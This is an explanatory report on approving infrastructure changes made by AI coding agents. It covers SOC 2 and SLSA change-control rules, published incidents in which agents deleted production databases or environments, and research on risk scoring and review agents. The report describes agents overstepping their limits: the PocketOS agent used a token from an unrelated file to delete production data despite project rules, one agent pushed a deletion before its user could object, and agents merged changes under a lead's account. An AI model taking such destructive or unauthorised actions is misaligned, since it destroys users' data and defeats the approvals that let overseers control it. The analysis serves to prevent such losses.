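Bashi AI cared about these records because its prospective clients wanted proof that it protected their documents. It was preparing for SOC 2, an examination in which an independent accountant reports on a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria. Under CC8.1, the criterion on change management, a company should authorise, test, approve and implement its changes in a controlled way.

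Manji notes that CC8.1 does not prescribe two-person review. AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) says that applying the criteria takes judgment, and it offers "points of focus" as guidance on each criterion. The AICPA revised these points in 2022 but did not change the criteria, as Colby (2023) explains in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*. The accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) says a company's controls need not address every point. Wolf & Company interprets the revision more strictly in *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, calling it critical that nobody can approve or test their own work.

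In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on the forum of the compliance company Vanta, a user asks whether anyone has passed an audit with AI review and no human approver for some changes, treating the program's pass or fail as the approval. Since September 2026, GitHub has let its Copilot reviewer submit approvals that count towards a repository's required number. Because CC8.1 doesn't name a method, a company could try to defend AI-only approval if it described the control openly. Bashi AI had a different problem, because an auditor would read its approvals as the technical lead's judgment, and the company cannot support that reading for 71 merges. By October 16, 43 of the 71 had reached production, where Manji expects an auditor to look. Manji plans to disclose the practice in the company's description of its system.

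Two-person rules are stricter. SLSA's *Source*, part of a framework for protecting software against tampering, requires at its highest level that two "trusted persons" agree to every change on a protected branch. It defines a trusted person as a human authorised by the organisation, so an agent cannot be one. If an agent opens a pull request under its own identity, two people have to review it, and they must approve the final version. The six outdated approvals in Bashi AI's stack would not have met that last requirement had the rule covered those branches.

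SLSA lets an organisation exempt a trusted robot, but only if nobody can alter its identity or code alone. Manji's sessions would hardly qualify, because one person wrote their instructions and lent them an account. Switching a control off also breaks its continuity, and the organisation may claim the control again only from a later version of the code. Bashi AI's script switched the rule off and on around individual merges, so each of those merges would have broken the control's continuity.

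SLSA requires the platform to show reviewers a clear representation of the result of accepting a change, and points to readable diffs as the way to do it. This requirement fits infrastructure badly, because the one-line diff of the encryption fix would meet it without showing the deletion.

### Records that would show a person's decision

Most of Manji's proposed remedies begin with giving agents separate identities. Scalr recommends this too, and in *Can AI agents change infrastructure and stay compliant* it asks for logs stored where the agent cannot write. Scalr argues that a log attributing fifty changes to "automation" is no use to an auditor.

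Separate accounts are not enough on GitHub, because the permission that lets an agent open a pull request also lets it submit reviews. Manji therefore suggests listing only people in the code-owners file, which records who is responsible for which files. If the repository requires a code owner's approval, an agent can still comment and approve, but its approval doesn't count. Only people should be able to change the protection settings. An agent's note that "the lead approved this" is not evidence of approval, since the agent can write it whether or not it is true.

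This table adapts Manji's list of auditors' questions. The saved plan is an addition for infrastructure changes.

| Question about a change | What GitHub's record shows | What a team should also keep |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved it? | The approving account and the time | Separate agent accounts, and a rule that counts only people's approvals |
| What did they approve? | The version of the code | The saved plan they saw |
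| Had the tests passed by then? | The time and result of each run | What the required check contained on that date |
| Was the gate on? | The current settings | Every change to the settings, with its author and reason |
| Who merged it? | The merging account | The session or script, and whose instruction it followed |

Bashi AI had only one of Manji's eight recommendations for teams in place during the study, a merge script that reads the required check itself. The others are untested. Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using the lead's account.

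Even a full set of these records would show only that a person pressed the button. A person can also give an agent their login, as Manji did, so approval has to require something that an agent on the same computer can't supply, such as a touch on a physical security key. To learn whether the approver understood a Terraform plan, a team could have them type the address of each database the plan will delete before the apply can start. For the encryption fix, the approver would have to type `aws_db_instance.orders` under their own name.

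## What approval did in reported incidents

A typed confirmation helps only if the system requires a person to enter it and that person knows what the typed name refers to. In the losses engineers and companies have described publicly, at least one of those conditions was usually missing. In three of the best-known cases, an agent deleted production infrastructure. At DataTalks.Club, the user approved the deletion without knowing what it covered. At AWS, an engineer's permissions let an agent skip the approval such a change would normally need. At PocketOS, the process did not require anyone's approval.

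### DataTalks.Club: a person agreed without seeing a plan

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community with free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On February 26, 2026, Claude Code deleted the database, network and servers behind its course platform, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes a longer chain of events.

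He wanted to host a second website on AWS and added it to the Terraform project that already managed the course platform. Claude Code recommended a separate project, but he refused because sharing one would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had just changed computers and forgotten that the Terraform state was still on the old one. Terraform found an empty state on the new laptop, so it planned to create everything again.

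He did not read that plan before the apply. He let the agent run both steps, and in *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview published by Rootly, which sells incident-management software, he says the agent reported about a hundred resources to create when he expected five or six. The apply had already started because he had switched off permission prompts, and he cancelled it partway through. He knew from the number alone that something was wrong, so a pause between plan and apply would probably have been enough for him to stop it.

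The agent then began deleting the duplicates one at a time with AWS's command-line tool. Grigorev had told it to leave production alone and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he fetched the state file from the old computer and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the new resources with the old ones. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the production state file replaced the new one, and Grigorev did not notice. When some deletions proved awkward, the agent switched to `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to remove the rest.

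Grigorev's two accounts differ slightly on what came next. In his own post, the agent announces that it will run the destroy command, and he does not stop it. In the interview, the agent suggests the command, and he thinks, "Let's nuke it." Either way, he knew which command was about to run, had a chance to refuse and thought it sensible. He therefore approved it, although he never answered a permission prompt. Neither account mentions a plan for that command, and his timeline refers to an "auto-approve" command, so Terraform would not have asked him for confirmation either. He writes that by delegating plan, apply and destroy to the agent, he removed the last safety layer.

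A permission prompt would probably not have saved Grigorev, because it would have shown `terraform destroy`, which he had already accepted. The command deleted production because Terraform was using the old state file. With the new one, it would have deleted a few duplicates instead. Only a list of what Terraform was about to destroy could have shown the difference, and he would have had to read it carefully. Terraform had created the duplicates from the same files that describe the production resources, so a duplicate and its original would have had the same address. Having to type the database's address would have helped him little unless he knew whether the cancelled apply had created a second database. The length of the list or the identifiers of the real resources would have been better clues.

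He knows Terraform well enough to teach it, and he told Rootly that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run a destroy. But he did not know that the agent had unpacked it there a few minutes earlier.

AWS had deleted the nightly snapshots along with the database, but its support staff found a copy that his console did not show and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows. Approval played no part in the recovery. He now reviews each plan and runs every command himself, protects the database against deletion, and keeps separate backups.

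### Amazon's Kiro: permissions let a change through

*An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026, Financial Times) reports that in mid-December 2025 AWS engineers let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes to Cost Explorer, a live system that shows customers what they spend on AWS. According to four people familiar with the matter, the agent decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers lost access for 13 hours. In Terraform's terms, the agent chose a replacement, as with the `orders` database.

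A second person would normally have had to approve the change. Employees told the newspaper that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, treating the tools as an extension of the engineer, and that the engineers involved had not needed a colleague's approval. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Its public reply blamed a misconfigured role and said no customer had contacted the company about the outage. By both accounts, an engineer's access let through a change that a colleague would normally have seen, and the dispute is over whether to blame AI.

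It is less clear what the engineer saw. Kiro may have asked whether it could delete the environment and received a yes, or the engineer may have let it work without asking. A senior employee told Rosner-Uddin that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which fits the second possibility better. Amazon's phrase, "user error", fits both. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion whether or not the engineer approved it. A second approver would have helped only if someone had shown them that the change would delete the environment.

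The newspaper also reported an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer, an older assistant. Amazon told the newspaper that both instances were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its public reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if something went wrong inside the company without disrupting AWS's services, but Amazon has not described what happened, so outsiders cannot tell whether a person approved anything.

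Older incidents support Amazon's argument that such mistakes can happen without AI. GitLab's *Incident review for 2022-11-30* (2022) describes an engineer who ran a routine task meant for a local development environment. A well-known open-source tool ran it on production instead, which removed a core component of the database system and caused about 13 million requests to fail. The review mentions no approval step and proposes, among other remedies, giving engineers read-only access to production by default. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2020-09-21* (2020) describes how a script meant to delete a test cluster deleted parts of the production cluster.

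Some users deliberately give agents broad access. The abstract of *The Day Claude Code Deleted My Cluster* (2026), a five-minute devopsdays Portland talk, describes how the speaker gave Claude Code full access to a deployment pipeline and stepped away for thirty seconds, during which it wrecked a cluster of servers. The speaker adds that the agent later deleted 250 clusters. The abstract does not explain how either deletion happened, but after granting the access, the speaker clearly had no part in the decision that led to the first.

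### PocketOS: nothing asked anyone

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder, Crane, gives the fullest account of how the company lost its database in April 2026. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. To do that it needed an access token, which it found in a file unrelated to its task.

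PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway gave such tokens authority over everything in the account, including deleting volumes. The agent deleted the production data with one call, which took nine seconds. Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so the call deleted them too. The latest copy PocketOS had elsewhere was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

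Railway's interface carried out the call without asking for confirmation. Crane does not say whether Cursor would normally have asked before running a command like this one. He says the project's rules prohibited the agent from taking destructive steps unless a user requested them, but argues that such rules are only advisory.

If someone had asked him to approve the deletion, he would have seen a web request containing the word `volumeDelete` and a long identifier, with no mention of production. A person who had requested a credential fix would have had good reason to refuse any deletion, but might have agreed if they believed the volume belonged to staging, because nothing in the request indicated otherwise.

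Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. He presents this as a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details a chatbot gives about itself. A model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation, which is not a record of what led to the action. The account of the token's permissions and the missing confirmation step does not depend on the agent's explanation.

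Crane is also a party to a dispute. He had consulted lawyers and blames Cursor and Railway, although his company left the token in a file and had no recent backup outside the volume. When he wrote, he believed that three months of bookings were gone, but The Verge reported that the data was eventually recovered.

He wants providers to require confirmation of destructive calls through a step that an agent cannot complete, such as typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. An agent that can find a token can also type a name, so only the message to another device would have required a person to decide.

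*How I took down prod*, by blendedlabs, describes a milder case from June 2026 in which a person did object, but too late. The developer's repository controlled a Kubernetes cluster through Flux, a tool that reads the repository every few minutes and makes the cluster match it. An agent identified a block of configuration as a duplicate, told the developer it would remove the block, and pushed the commit before the developer could press Escape. The developer wrote "wait, don't delete that", but Flux had already applied the commit. The block was the root of the configuration, so Flux deleted or cut off everything that depended on it.

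Restoring service took about 11 minutes. The developer had made the same mistake before and understood it at once. The developer would probably have prevented the outage if the agent had asked a question and waited for the answer. Instead, the agent announced what it was doing, and the developer had only a few seconds to object. The developer describes saying "yes, go ahead" to good suggestions for an hour beforehand and calls that rhythm "blinding".

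### Changes that people reviewed before coding agents

Post-mortems from before coding agents describe changes that went through review and still deleted production systems. These cases are relevant because HashiCorp or Scalr could object that none of the deletions above went through a proper approval gate.

Atlassian set out to delete an old app from customers' sites (Atlassian, 2022). The team that requested the deletion supplied identifiers for entire sites instead of identifiers for the app, and the deletion interface accepted both without a warning. Colleagues reviewed the script under the company's standard process, but they concentrated on which interface it called and how, and did not check what the identifiers referred to. Tests in staging could not have exposed the mistake, because those identifiers did not exist there. A first production run on 30 sites had worked because it used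 correct identifiers collected earlier. The next run deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers, some of whom waited up to 14 days to get them back.

At InfluxData, a database company, engineers write short configuration templates, and a program expands them into the full list of objects that a cluster should contain. Reviewers inspect the expanded list before anyone merges the change. InfluxData's *Deleting Production in a Few Easy Steps (and How to Fix It)* describes an incident in which an error in the automation named a new application `app01` instead of `app02`, and the reviewers missed the difference. ArgoCD, the tool that applies the list, treated the new entry as a new version of the existing `app01` and replaced that application, which was the company's main product. The product was down for almost six hours.

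The change looked to the reviewers like an addition, but a Terraform plan would have marked it as a replacement. InfluxData later put each object in its own file so that a similar mistake would show up as an overwrite.

In May 2023 Microsoft lost 17 production databases at Azure DevOps in Brazil, where service stopped for more than ten hours. A Microsoft engineering manager, quoted by Data Center Dynamics, explained that a large pull request had replaced old programming calls with new ones throughout the code. "Hidden within this pull request" was one call that deleted a whole database server, where the old call had deleted a single database. Microsoft did not catch the error in internal testing because no snapshot there was old enough to trigger the faulty cleanup job. The explanation does not describe the review, but a reviewer would have had to find one wrong substitution among many nearly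 identical correct ones.

Sometimes the harmful part of a change looks too small to matter. In November 2022, a pull request at the online fashion shop Zalando adjusted the settings of a test account and also misspelled "metadata" as "metadpata". The tool that reads the file could no longer find any accounts, treated them all as due to be closed, and began deleting the records that direct web traffic to the shop. An error partway through limited the damage. Ocytko and Roccia (2024) write in *Tale of 'metadpata'* that reviewers often misjudge such tools because they expect them to act only within the scope of the change.

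iximiuz Labs' *Incident replay*, a training exercise based on an outage at the travel company Skyscanner in August 2021, tells a similar story. Two characters went missing from a configuration file in a change that the company had described internally as having no effect, and an automated tool deleted 478 services around the world. The exercise does not mention who reviewed the change, but anyone who trusted the description would have had no reason to look further.

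A preview can also contribute to an incident. Xia (2019), in *How Spotify Accidentally Deleted All Its Kube Clusters with No User Impact*, recalls deleting a 50-node production cluster, believing it was a test cluster. A month later, Spotify's engineers were describing their clusters in code to prevent a repeat. The builds that ran for review altered the shared Terraform state without the engineers' knowledge, two pull requests were merged in the wrong order, and they lost another cluster. Afterwards Spotify posted the output of a dry run on each pull request, required an approving review, and made a build fail if the dry run contained words such as "destroy".

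The reviewers at these companies looked at scripts, settings or code that did not show the consequences. None of the companies describes an approver who read a plan with the deletion clearly marked and approved it anyway. The cases are therefore strong evidence against approving infrastructure changes from the diff alone, but provide much less evidence about how well people read plans. They also don't clearly support using Monperrus's reviewing agent. An agent given the same Atlassian script would have needed to look up the identifiers, and a short program could have done that too.

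### Sorting the cases

The table leaves out incidents whose accounts do not show whether anyone had to approve or what a reviewer saw.

| Incident | Approval | What the person could see | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Never asked for | Nothing before the deletion | A token limited to web domains |
| blendedlabs | Never asked for | The agent's announcement, seconds before the push | A pause for an answer |
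| AWS Cost Explorer | Bypassed by broad permissions | Unknown | A narrower role |
| DataTalks.Club | Given without understanding | The command, but no list of what it would destroy | A separate Terraform project, or reading the destroy plan |
| Atlassian | Given without understanding | A script with identifiers | A check of what each identifier referred to |
| InfluxData | Given without understanding | A full list in which a replacement looked like an addition | A warning about duplicate names |

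The categories overlap. PocketOS's token and the AWS engineer's access were both far too broad, and DataTalks.Club's approval prompts were already switched off when Grigorev gave his informal consent. The categories still matter because the remedies differ. A confirmation step could have helped PocketOS, but Grigorev would probably have confirmed.

In four of the six cases, the approver or potential approver had no reliable view of what would be deleted. The same may be true of the Cost Explorer case. The developer at blendedlabs did have a reliable view and needed only more time to review it.

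### What incident reports leave out

The two forum users who found that Terraform planned to replace their databases are the closest published examples of a person catching a problem by reading a plan. They were asking for help, and neither would have filed an incident report, because nothing had happened. Grigorev's cancelled apply is on record only because a destroy followed it. Collections such as *Kubernetes Failure Stories*, a public catalogue of outages, list what went wrong at each company, so they leave out plans that reviewers rejected.

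Incident reports leave out the harmful plans that approvers stopped, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate. Suppose approvers at one company stop 90 of 100 harmful plans, and approvers at another stop none of 10. Each company then has ten incidents to report, and someone reading the post-mortems would think the two teams were equally careless. Reports also omit harmless changes, so they cannot show how often agents' infrastructure changes end badly.

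The published cases also ended unusually well. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS got their data back, Atlassian says no customer lost more than five minutes of data, and InfluxData and Microsoft reported no data loss. Companies may be more willing to publish accounts of incidents they recovered from. A company that lost its only copy of its customers' records may be dealing with lawyers or may have closed.

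Reporting customs also affect what the reports say about people. The template for GitLab's review states that a root cause can "never be a person" and tells writers to describe the system and the context. That rule encourages engineers to be candid about mistakes, but under it, a reviewer who approved a change without reading it would probably appear in the report as a gap in the process. Individuals writing about their own mistakes are freer to admit inattention, as Grigorev does, but they rely on memory, and his two accounts differ on whether the agent asked him.

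Companies may have better evidence that they haven't published. A company that uses HCP Terraform could count the plans with deletions that its approvers rejected, ask the approvers what they had noticed, and compare the count with its losses. None of these post-mortems includes such a count.

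## Which changes to put before a person

If approvers read less carefully as requests pile up, a team can send them fewer changes, as AWS and others in the middle group propose. The team then needs a way to pick out the risky changes. A program can apply fixed rules to the plan, or a model can estimate each change's risk.

### Rules that read the plan

Open Policy Agent is an open-source program that checks data, such as a Terraform plan, against written rules. Its tutorial *Terraform Testing* assigns points to every planned action, including 100 for deleting a group of servers, 10 for creating one and 1 for modifying one. The program authorises a plan by itself if the total is below 30 and the plan doesn't change AWS access permissions. The tutorial presents this as a way to approve routine changes automatically and reduce reviewers' workload.

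Other products use different criteria. Terrakube, a platform for running Terraform, supplies a rule that pauses for approval when a plan has more than five deletions or a high weighted score. An example rule from Spacelift sends every update and deletion to a person. AWS's *enum RequireApproval* lists three settings for the Cloud Development Kit, which defines infrastructure in ordinary programming languages: never ask for approval, ask about any change, or ask only about security-related changes. In a blog post, AWS builds a pipeline on the last idea, asking a security engineer for approval only when a change adds permission statements or network traffic rules.

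These rules would treat the two changes from earlier examples very differently:

| Rule | Cost label on 60 servers | Replacement of the `orders` database |
|---|---|---|
| Points, as in the tutorial | Held, if each label costs one point | Approved, if the team gave databases no points |
| More than five deletions | Approved | Approved, unless the weighted score is high |
| Every update or deletion | Held | Held |
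| Only new permissions or traffic rules | Approved | Approved |

The number of changes in a plan is a poor guide to whether a person should review it, because one deletion can matter more than 60 updates. A better rule would require a person's approval whenever a plan deletes or replaces a stateful resource, or widens a permission. The check for deletions and replacements is easy to write, since it only filters the computed list of deletions by resource type.

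Widened permissions are harder to detect. Terraform shows a changed access policy as an in-place update, and a program has to work out whether the new text allows more than the old. Gemini's deceptive fixes in TerraProbe left access as wide as before. Alsaid and colleagues note that such fixes still produce a valid plan, so they recommend comparing it with the plan from before the repair and having a person judge whether the weakness is gone. They also want a simulator that tests what an access policy permits, which none of the automated repair systems they surveyed had.

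A plan can also lack a value that the rule needs. Open Policy Agent's current tutorial, *Terraform*, warns that the plan's JSON omits the results of functions Terraform has not yet evaluated, and tells users to check that the information is there before writing a rule. A careful team would have the program send the change to a person whenever a relevant value is missing or Terraform can't produce a plan.

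### Risk scores from a model

Fixed rules find only the dangers that somebody thought to list. A model trained on past incidents might find others. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) explains that holding back a random 10% of changes would catch about 10% of severe incidents, so a useful model has to catch a much larger share while holding back the same number of changes.

Amazon's Prime Video division wanted such a model because it stops all deployments during live sport, however harmless they are. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, used incident reports to identify 149 code changes that had caused trouble and added 2,831 that had not, to match the roughly 5% of production changes that lead to a reported incident. They described each change by 28 features of its diff, such as how deeply its logic is nested, and trained a classifier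 on them. For comparison, they gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the diff, the features and six labelled examples, and asked it directly. Per 1,000 changes, of which 50 are risky, their rates work out as follows:

| | Changes flagged for a person | Risky changes among them | Risky changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 43 | 39 | 11 |
| Language model asked directly | 248 | 39 | 11 |

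Both catch about the same number, but reviewers would read nearly six times as many changes with the language model. The classifier may be less precise in use, because Kurup and colleagues tested it on held-out parts of the same data rather than on later deployments. Its precision was also lower on a public dataset of Apache projects, at 69% instead of 93%.

The features are a poor fit for Terraform. The strongest signals came from the structure and complexity of the code, while the number of lines changed added nothing. The model also doesn't use the Terraform plan as input. The encryption fix is one line in a file with no nested logic, so a score of this kind would probably rate it among the safest changes of the week.

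Meta combines a risk score with fixed rules on a much larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes a system that has examined more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Meta's coding agent follows a standing set of instructions for each type of task, and only sets with a clean record over the past 60 days qualify. Their changes usually need a risk score among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if Meta has listed the instructions as having a strong safety record. A language model must then rate the change as safe with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Code covered by financial reporting law always goes to a person.

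The changes the system examined caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and people reversed them a third as often. Meta chose these changes for being low-risk, so they should have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this in part by declining to call the difference causal. Meta's experts also examined every incident and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer". This seems to mean that a reviewer would have missed them too, which would support Monperrus, but the paper does not explain how the experts judged this.

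Adams and colleagues give an example in which the score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 40% of incident-causing changes would go through without review. A team can accept that for web pages it can roll back within minutes. It would be a poor choice for databases, since a program can find every planned deletion by reading a list.

### Which kinds of change to delegate

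In a third approach, Barrak and colleagues sorted infrastructure pull requests by the kind of work. If maintainers merged silent agents' work of one kind about as often as people's, the researchers put that kind in a "delegate" group, unless at least 15% of agents' changes widened permissions, at least 15% might destroy a stateful resource, or at least 5% introduced a wasteful configuration. Kinds that met any of those thresholds went into a group for targeted review instead. Where maintainers merged agents' work clearly less often, the researchers asked for further evidence.

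| Kind of change | May destroy a stateful resource | Widens permissions | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify settings | 7.5% | 10.4% | Delegate |
| Fix something broken | 4.2% | 11.9% | Delegate |
| Create new infrastructure | 2.5% | 10.5% | Targeted review |
| Extend a module | 5.6% | 24.1% | Targeted review |
| Migrate | 25.3% | 12.3% | Targeted review |
| Refactor | 15.2% | 2.0% | Targeted review |
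| Remove | 27.9% | 1.7% | Targeted review |
| Upgrade versions | 3.4% | 1.1% | Further evidence needed |

About a quarter of agents' migrations and removals may therefore destroy something that holds data, and nearly a quarter of their extensions widen permissions. These are sensible changes to review first.

The groups are a weaker basis for deciding which changes nobody needs to review. Barrak and colleagues set the thresholds after seeing the results and call them exploratory. A limit of 10% for widened permissions, instead of 15%, would have moved modifications and fixes into targeted review. The researchers checked the destructive label against only three positive cases, and the models assigned it from diffs, not plans. The groups also depend partly on merge rates, so if reviewers approve a kind of change without reading it, its high merge rate makes it look suitable for delegation.

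The encryption fix changes a setting of an existing resource, which makes it a modification. By this scheme, a team would delegate it.

New infrastructure is in the review group because 39.4% of the changes in which agents created infrastructure introduced a wasteful configuration. The most common was not keeping a project's Terraform state in shared storage. Barrak and colleagues treat this as a sustainability problem, but Grigorev's loss also began with a state file left on an old laptop. In matched pairs of pull requests, people introduced wasteful configurations about as often as agents did (10.3% and 10.4%). A program can check every change for shared state, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

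### A thousand pull requests

Of the pull requests from silent agents, 4.5% were destructive. This figure is adjusted for the labelling models' errors, so it estimates the share that a careful person would mark as destructive from the diff. A team that sent only destructive pull requests to a person would send 45 of every 1,000 from these agents and merge the other 955 after automated checks.

At the earlier pace of about an hour for the median silent-agent change, reviewers' work falls from 1,000 hours to 45. Adding the 14.2% of pull requests that widen permissions brings the number to review to between 142 and 187, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Selecting by kind of work would be far less efficient. The five kinds marked for targeted review make up 52% of silent agents' pull requests, so people would review 520 at least partially, while roughly 11 of the 147 modifications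 might destroy a stateful resource and get no review.

If the selection is based on the diff and nobody runs a plan for the 955 unselected changes, they can still include some that delete a resource without the diff showing it, such as a rename without a `moved` block or the database that a team restored from an unencrypted snapshot. Nobody knows how common such cases are. If they made up 1% of the 955, about ten deletions would go ahead without a person seeing them, in addition to any that the diff showed but the selection missed.

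Running the rule on the plan closes most of this gap. Terraform would plan all 1,000 changes, and a program would stop every one that deletes a stateful resource, including those ten. The number sent to a person might rise above 45 because of the hidden cases, or fall because the label also covers changes that could destroy something but don't. The rule has to run again on the plan that Terraform will apply, since a preview can go out of date. The rule would still pass harmful changes that neither delete anything nor widen a permission, such as a shorter backup period. Monperrus would rely on a reviewing agent for those.

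### How well agents find known bugs

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could replace human reviewers. "Lights-off" is their term for having AI both write and review the code, as at StrongDM. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and so has an interest in review agents.

The researchers collected real bugs from the history of 98 open-source projects. Reviewers had pointed out half of these bugs in comments before the merge. The rest were fixed later, and the researchers traced them back to the pull requests that introduced them. They built 1,000 tasks this way and another 800 from two private repositories at a large company. In each task, the agent received the project as it stood at the time, along with the proposed change and its description, but was not told that there was a bug. It listed its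 findings in order of severity, and three language models judged whether any matched the known bug.

The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of the open-source tasks, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. The best agent's rate was 79.6% for bugs that reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% for those found only afterwards. The second figure is good evidence for Monperrus's view, since those bugs had already got past whatever human review the projects had. A review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes, so reviewing the 955 would cost less than $3,000.

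Human reviewers and the best agent together would have caught 82.1% of the bugs. People were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while agents did better on severe bugs. People may therefore still miss serious errors when machines handle the minor ones.

Yang and colleagues also looked at where agents fail, and several of the conditions resemble infrastructure work:

- The odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff as when finding it took other files, knowledge of the project or running the code.
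- The odds were about half as high when the pull request was itself a bug fix. The researchers suspect that agents concentrate on whether the fix works and pay less attention to what else it breaks.
- Larger changes, and changes that mixed several kinds of file, lowered the odds further.

On the company's private repositories, agents' performance dropped by up to 25.5%, partly because fewer of the bugs were visible in the diff. Agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. Only 8% of their steps involved running code. In one task, every model accepted a faulty condition because a comment and the pull request's description both said it worked.

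The encryption fix would be a hard case on most of these counts, because it resolves a security finding, its description is accurate, and the diff does not show the deletion. An agent that ran a plan would see the deletion at once, so a team that uses a reviewing agent should give it the plan.

The benchmark covers five programming languages, none of them used mainly for infrastructure, and Yang and colleagues warn that results may differ for code that is mostly configuration. The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 reported about six findings per review, and the researchers checked only whether one of them matched the known bug. If an agent with the power to block merges raised many false alarms, engineers would soon learn to override it.

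Yang and colleagues measured rapid improvement in the agents, but still conclude that teams can leave people out only for narrow changes with minor consequences, and that an accountable person should keep the final decision on the rest. This is the middle group's position.

### Faults that only a specification reveals

Some faults can't be found even by reading the whole repository, because the rule the code breaks is written elsewhere. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, tested this with small Python functions, each with one planted bug. Models reviewed each function five times without being told what it should do. For comparison, a program checked each function against an executable specification, a set of written examples of the required behaviour.

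In the first experiment, Claude found every textbook mistake, such as counting one item too many, in every run. The bugs in the second involved rules from particular trades. Claude always found three of them, found another in four runs out of five, and never found the last, in which the code used the wrong method for estimating interest rates between two dates. The code was tidy, and nothing in it showed that bond traders calculate the rate differently.

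The third experiment used four reviewing tools from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. One function broke a rule from published medical coding guidelines, and none of the tools caught the error in any of the 20 runs. In another function, the bug swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Google's model caught it every time, but the reviews from Anthropic's Claude described the swapped figures as the correct rule in all five runs.

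Zietsman calls these results directional only. The author planted the bugs and wrote specifications to target them, so the specifications were bound to catch them. Amazon's tool ran on an Anthropic model, so the four were not fully independent. The result still casts doubt on Monperrus's plan to run several agents and require them to agree, since reviewers that all lack the same fact will agree on the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues found that pooling reviews from three different models raised detection by only one to four percentage points, at about three and a half times the cost.

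No published guideline contains the fact that a particular database holds the only copy of last year's sales. Someone who knows this can write it down as a rule, for example that Terraform must never delete a database labelled as the primary record. The rule then applies to every plan, however tired the approver is. But a person has to know which databases need the label, and Zietsman accepts that no check can catch a fault in the specification itself.

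### Making a missed deletion recoverable

Rules, risk scores, agents and people will each let some bad changes through, so a team also has to decide how much damage a bad change can do. The forum user who added `storage_encrypted = true` lost nothing because `prevent_destroy` stopped the plan. But that setting works only inside Terraform, so it can't stop an agent from deleting a database with AWS's command-line tool, as Grigorev's agent did with the duplicates. It also disappears if someone removes the resource's whole block from the files.

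Deletion protection is a setting on the database, so AWS refuses the deletion whichever tool requests it. With it on, the apply for the encryption fix would stop with an error and `orders` would not be deleted. Anyone with sufficient permissions can switch it off first, so a person should also have to approve any change that removes protection or shortens how long backups are kept.

Backups help when other protections fail, but only if they aren't deleted along with the database, as PocketOS's and DataTalks.Club's were. A team can keep copies in a separate AWS account for which neither the agent nor the engineers who use the agent have credentials. Separate accounts for testing and production also limit what an agent can delete. If PocketOS's agent had held a token that worked only in staging, it would have deleted only a test copy when it guessed wrong about the volume.

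A team can only find out whether a backup works by restoring it. It should time the restore, which can be slow, as it was for some of Atlassian's customers. Even if the restore works, a team that takes a snapshot at midnight and loses the database at five in the afternoon loses 17 hours of orders.

These measures change which approvals are worth asking for. If a team can restore a deleted database with an hour's work, it can reasonably let an agent delete it unattended. But a widened permission can let a stranger copy data, and nobody can make that data secret again. A team with good backups may therefore do better to spend its reviewers' time on permissions than on deletions.

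### Typed confirmations and delays

None of the experiments above tested whether typing a resource's name stops people from approving its deletion, and the closest evidence is mixed. Wolfe and colleagues found that forcing people to respond more slowly did not help them find rare targets. In Vance's experiment with phone warnings, people followed the rule for longer when the warnings kept changing their appearance, and having to type a different name each time might have a similar effect. Unlike a forced pause, typing the name also shows the approver which resource will be deleted, though this would not have helped Grigorev much.

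Meta merges approved agent changes only after a delay, during which a reviewer can still reject them. Adams and colleagues do not say how long the delay lasts or how often reviewers use it to reject a change. Such a delay helps only if someone examines the change in that time, which a busy team may not do.

Delaying permanent deletion demands much less of people. After its 2022 outage, Atlassian resolved to make deletions reversible for a period across its systems. If a cloud provider did the same with databases, a deleted `orders` database would stop responding, but its data would remain for some days. Customers would complain within minutes, and an engineer could restore the database even if nobody had noticed the deletion in the plan.
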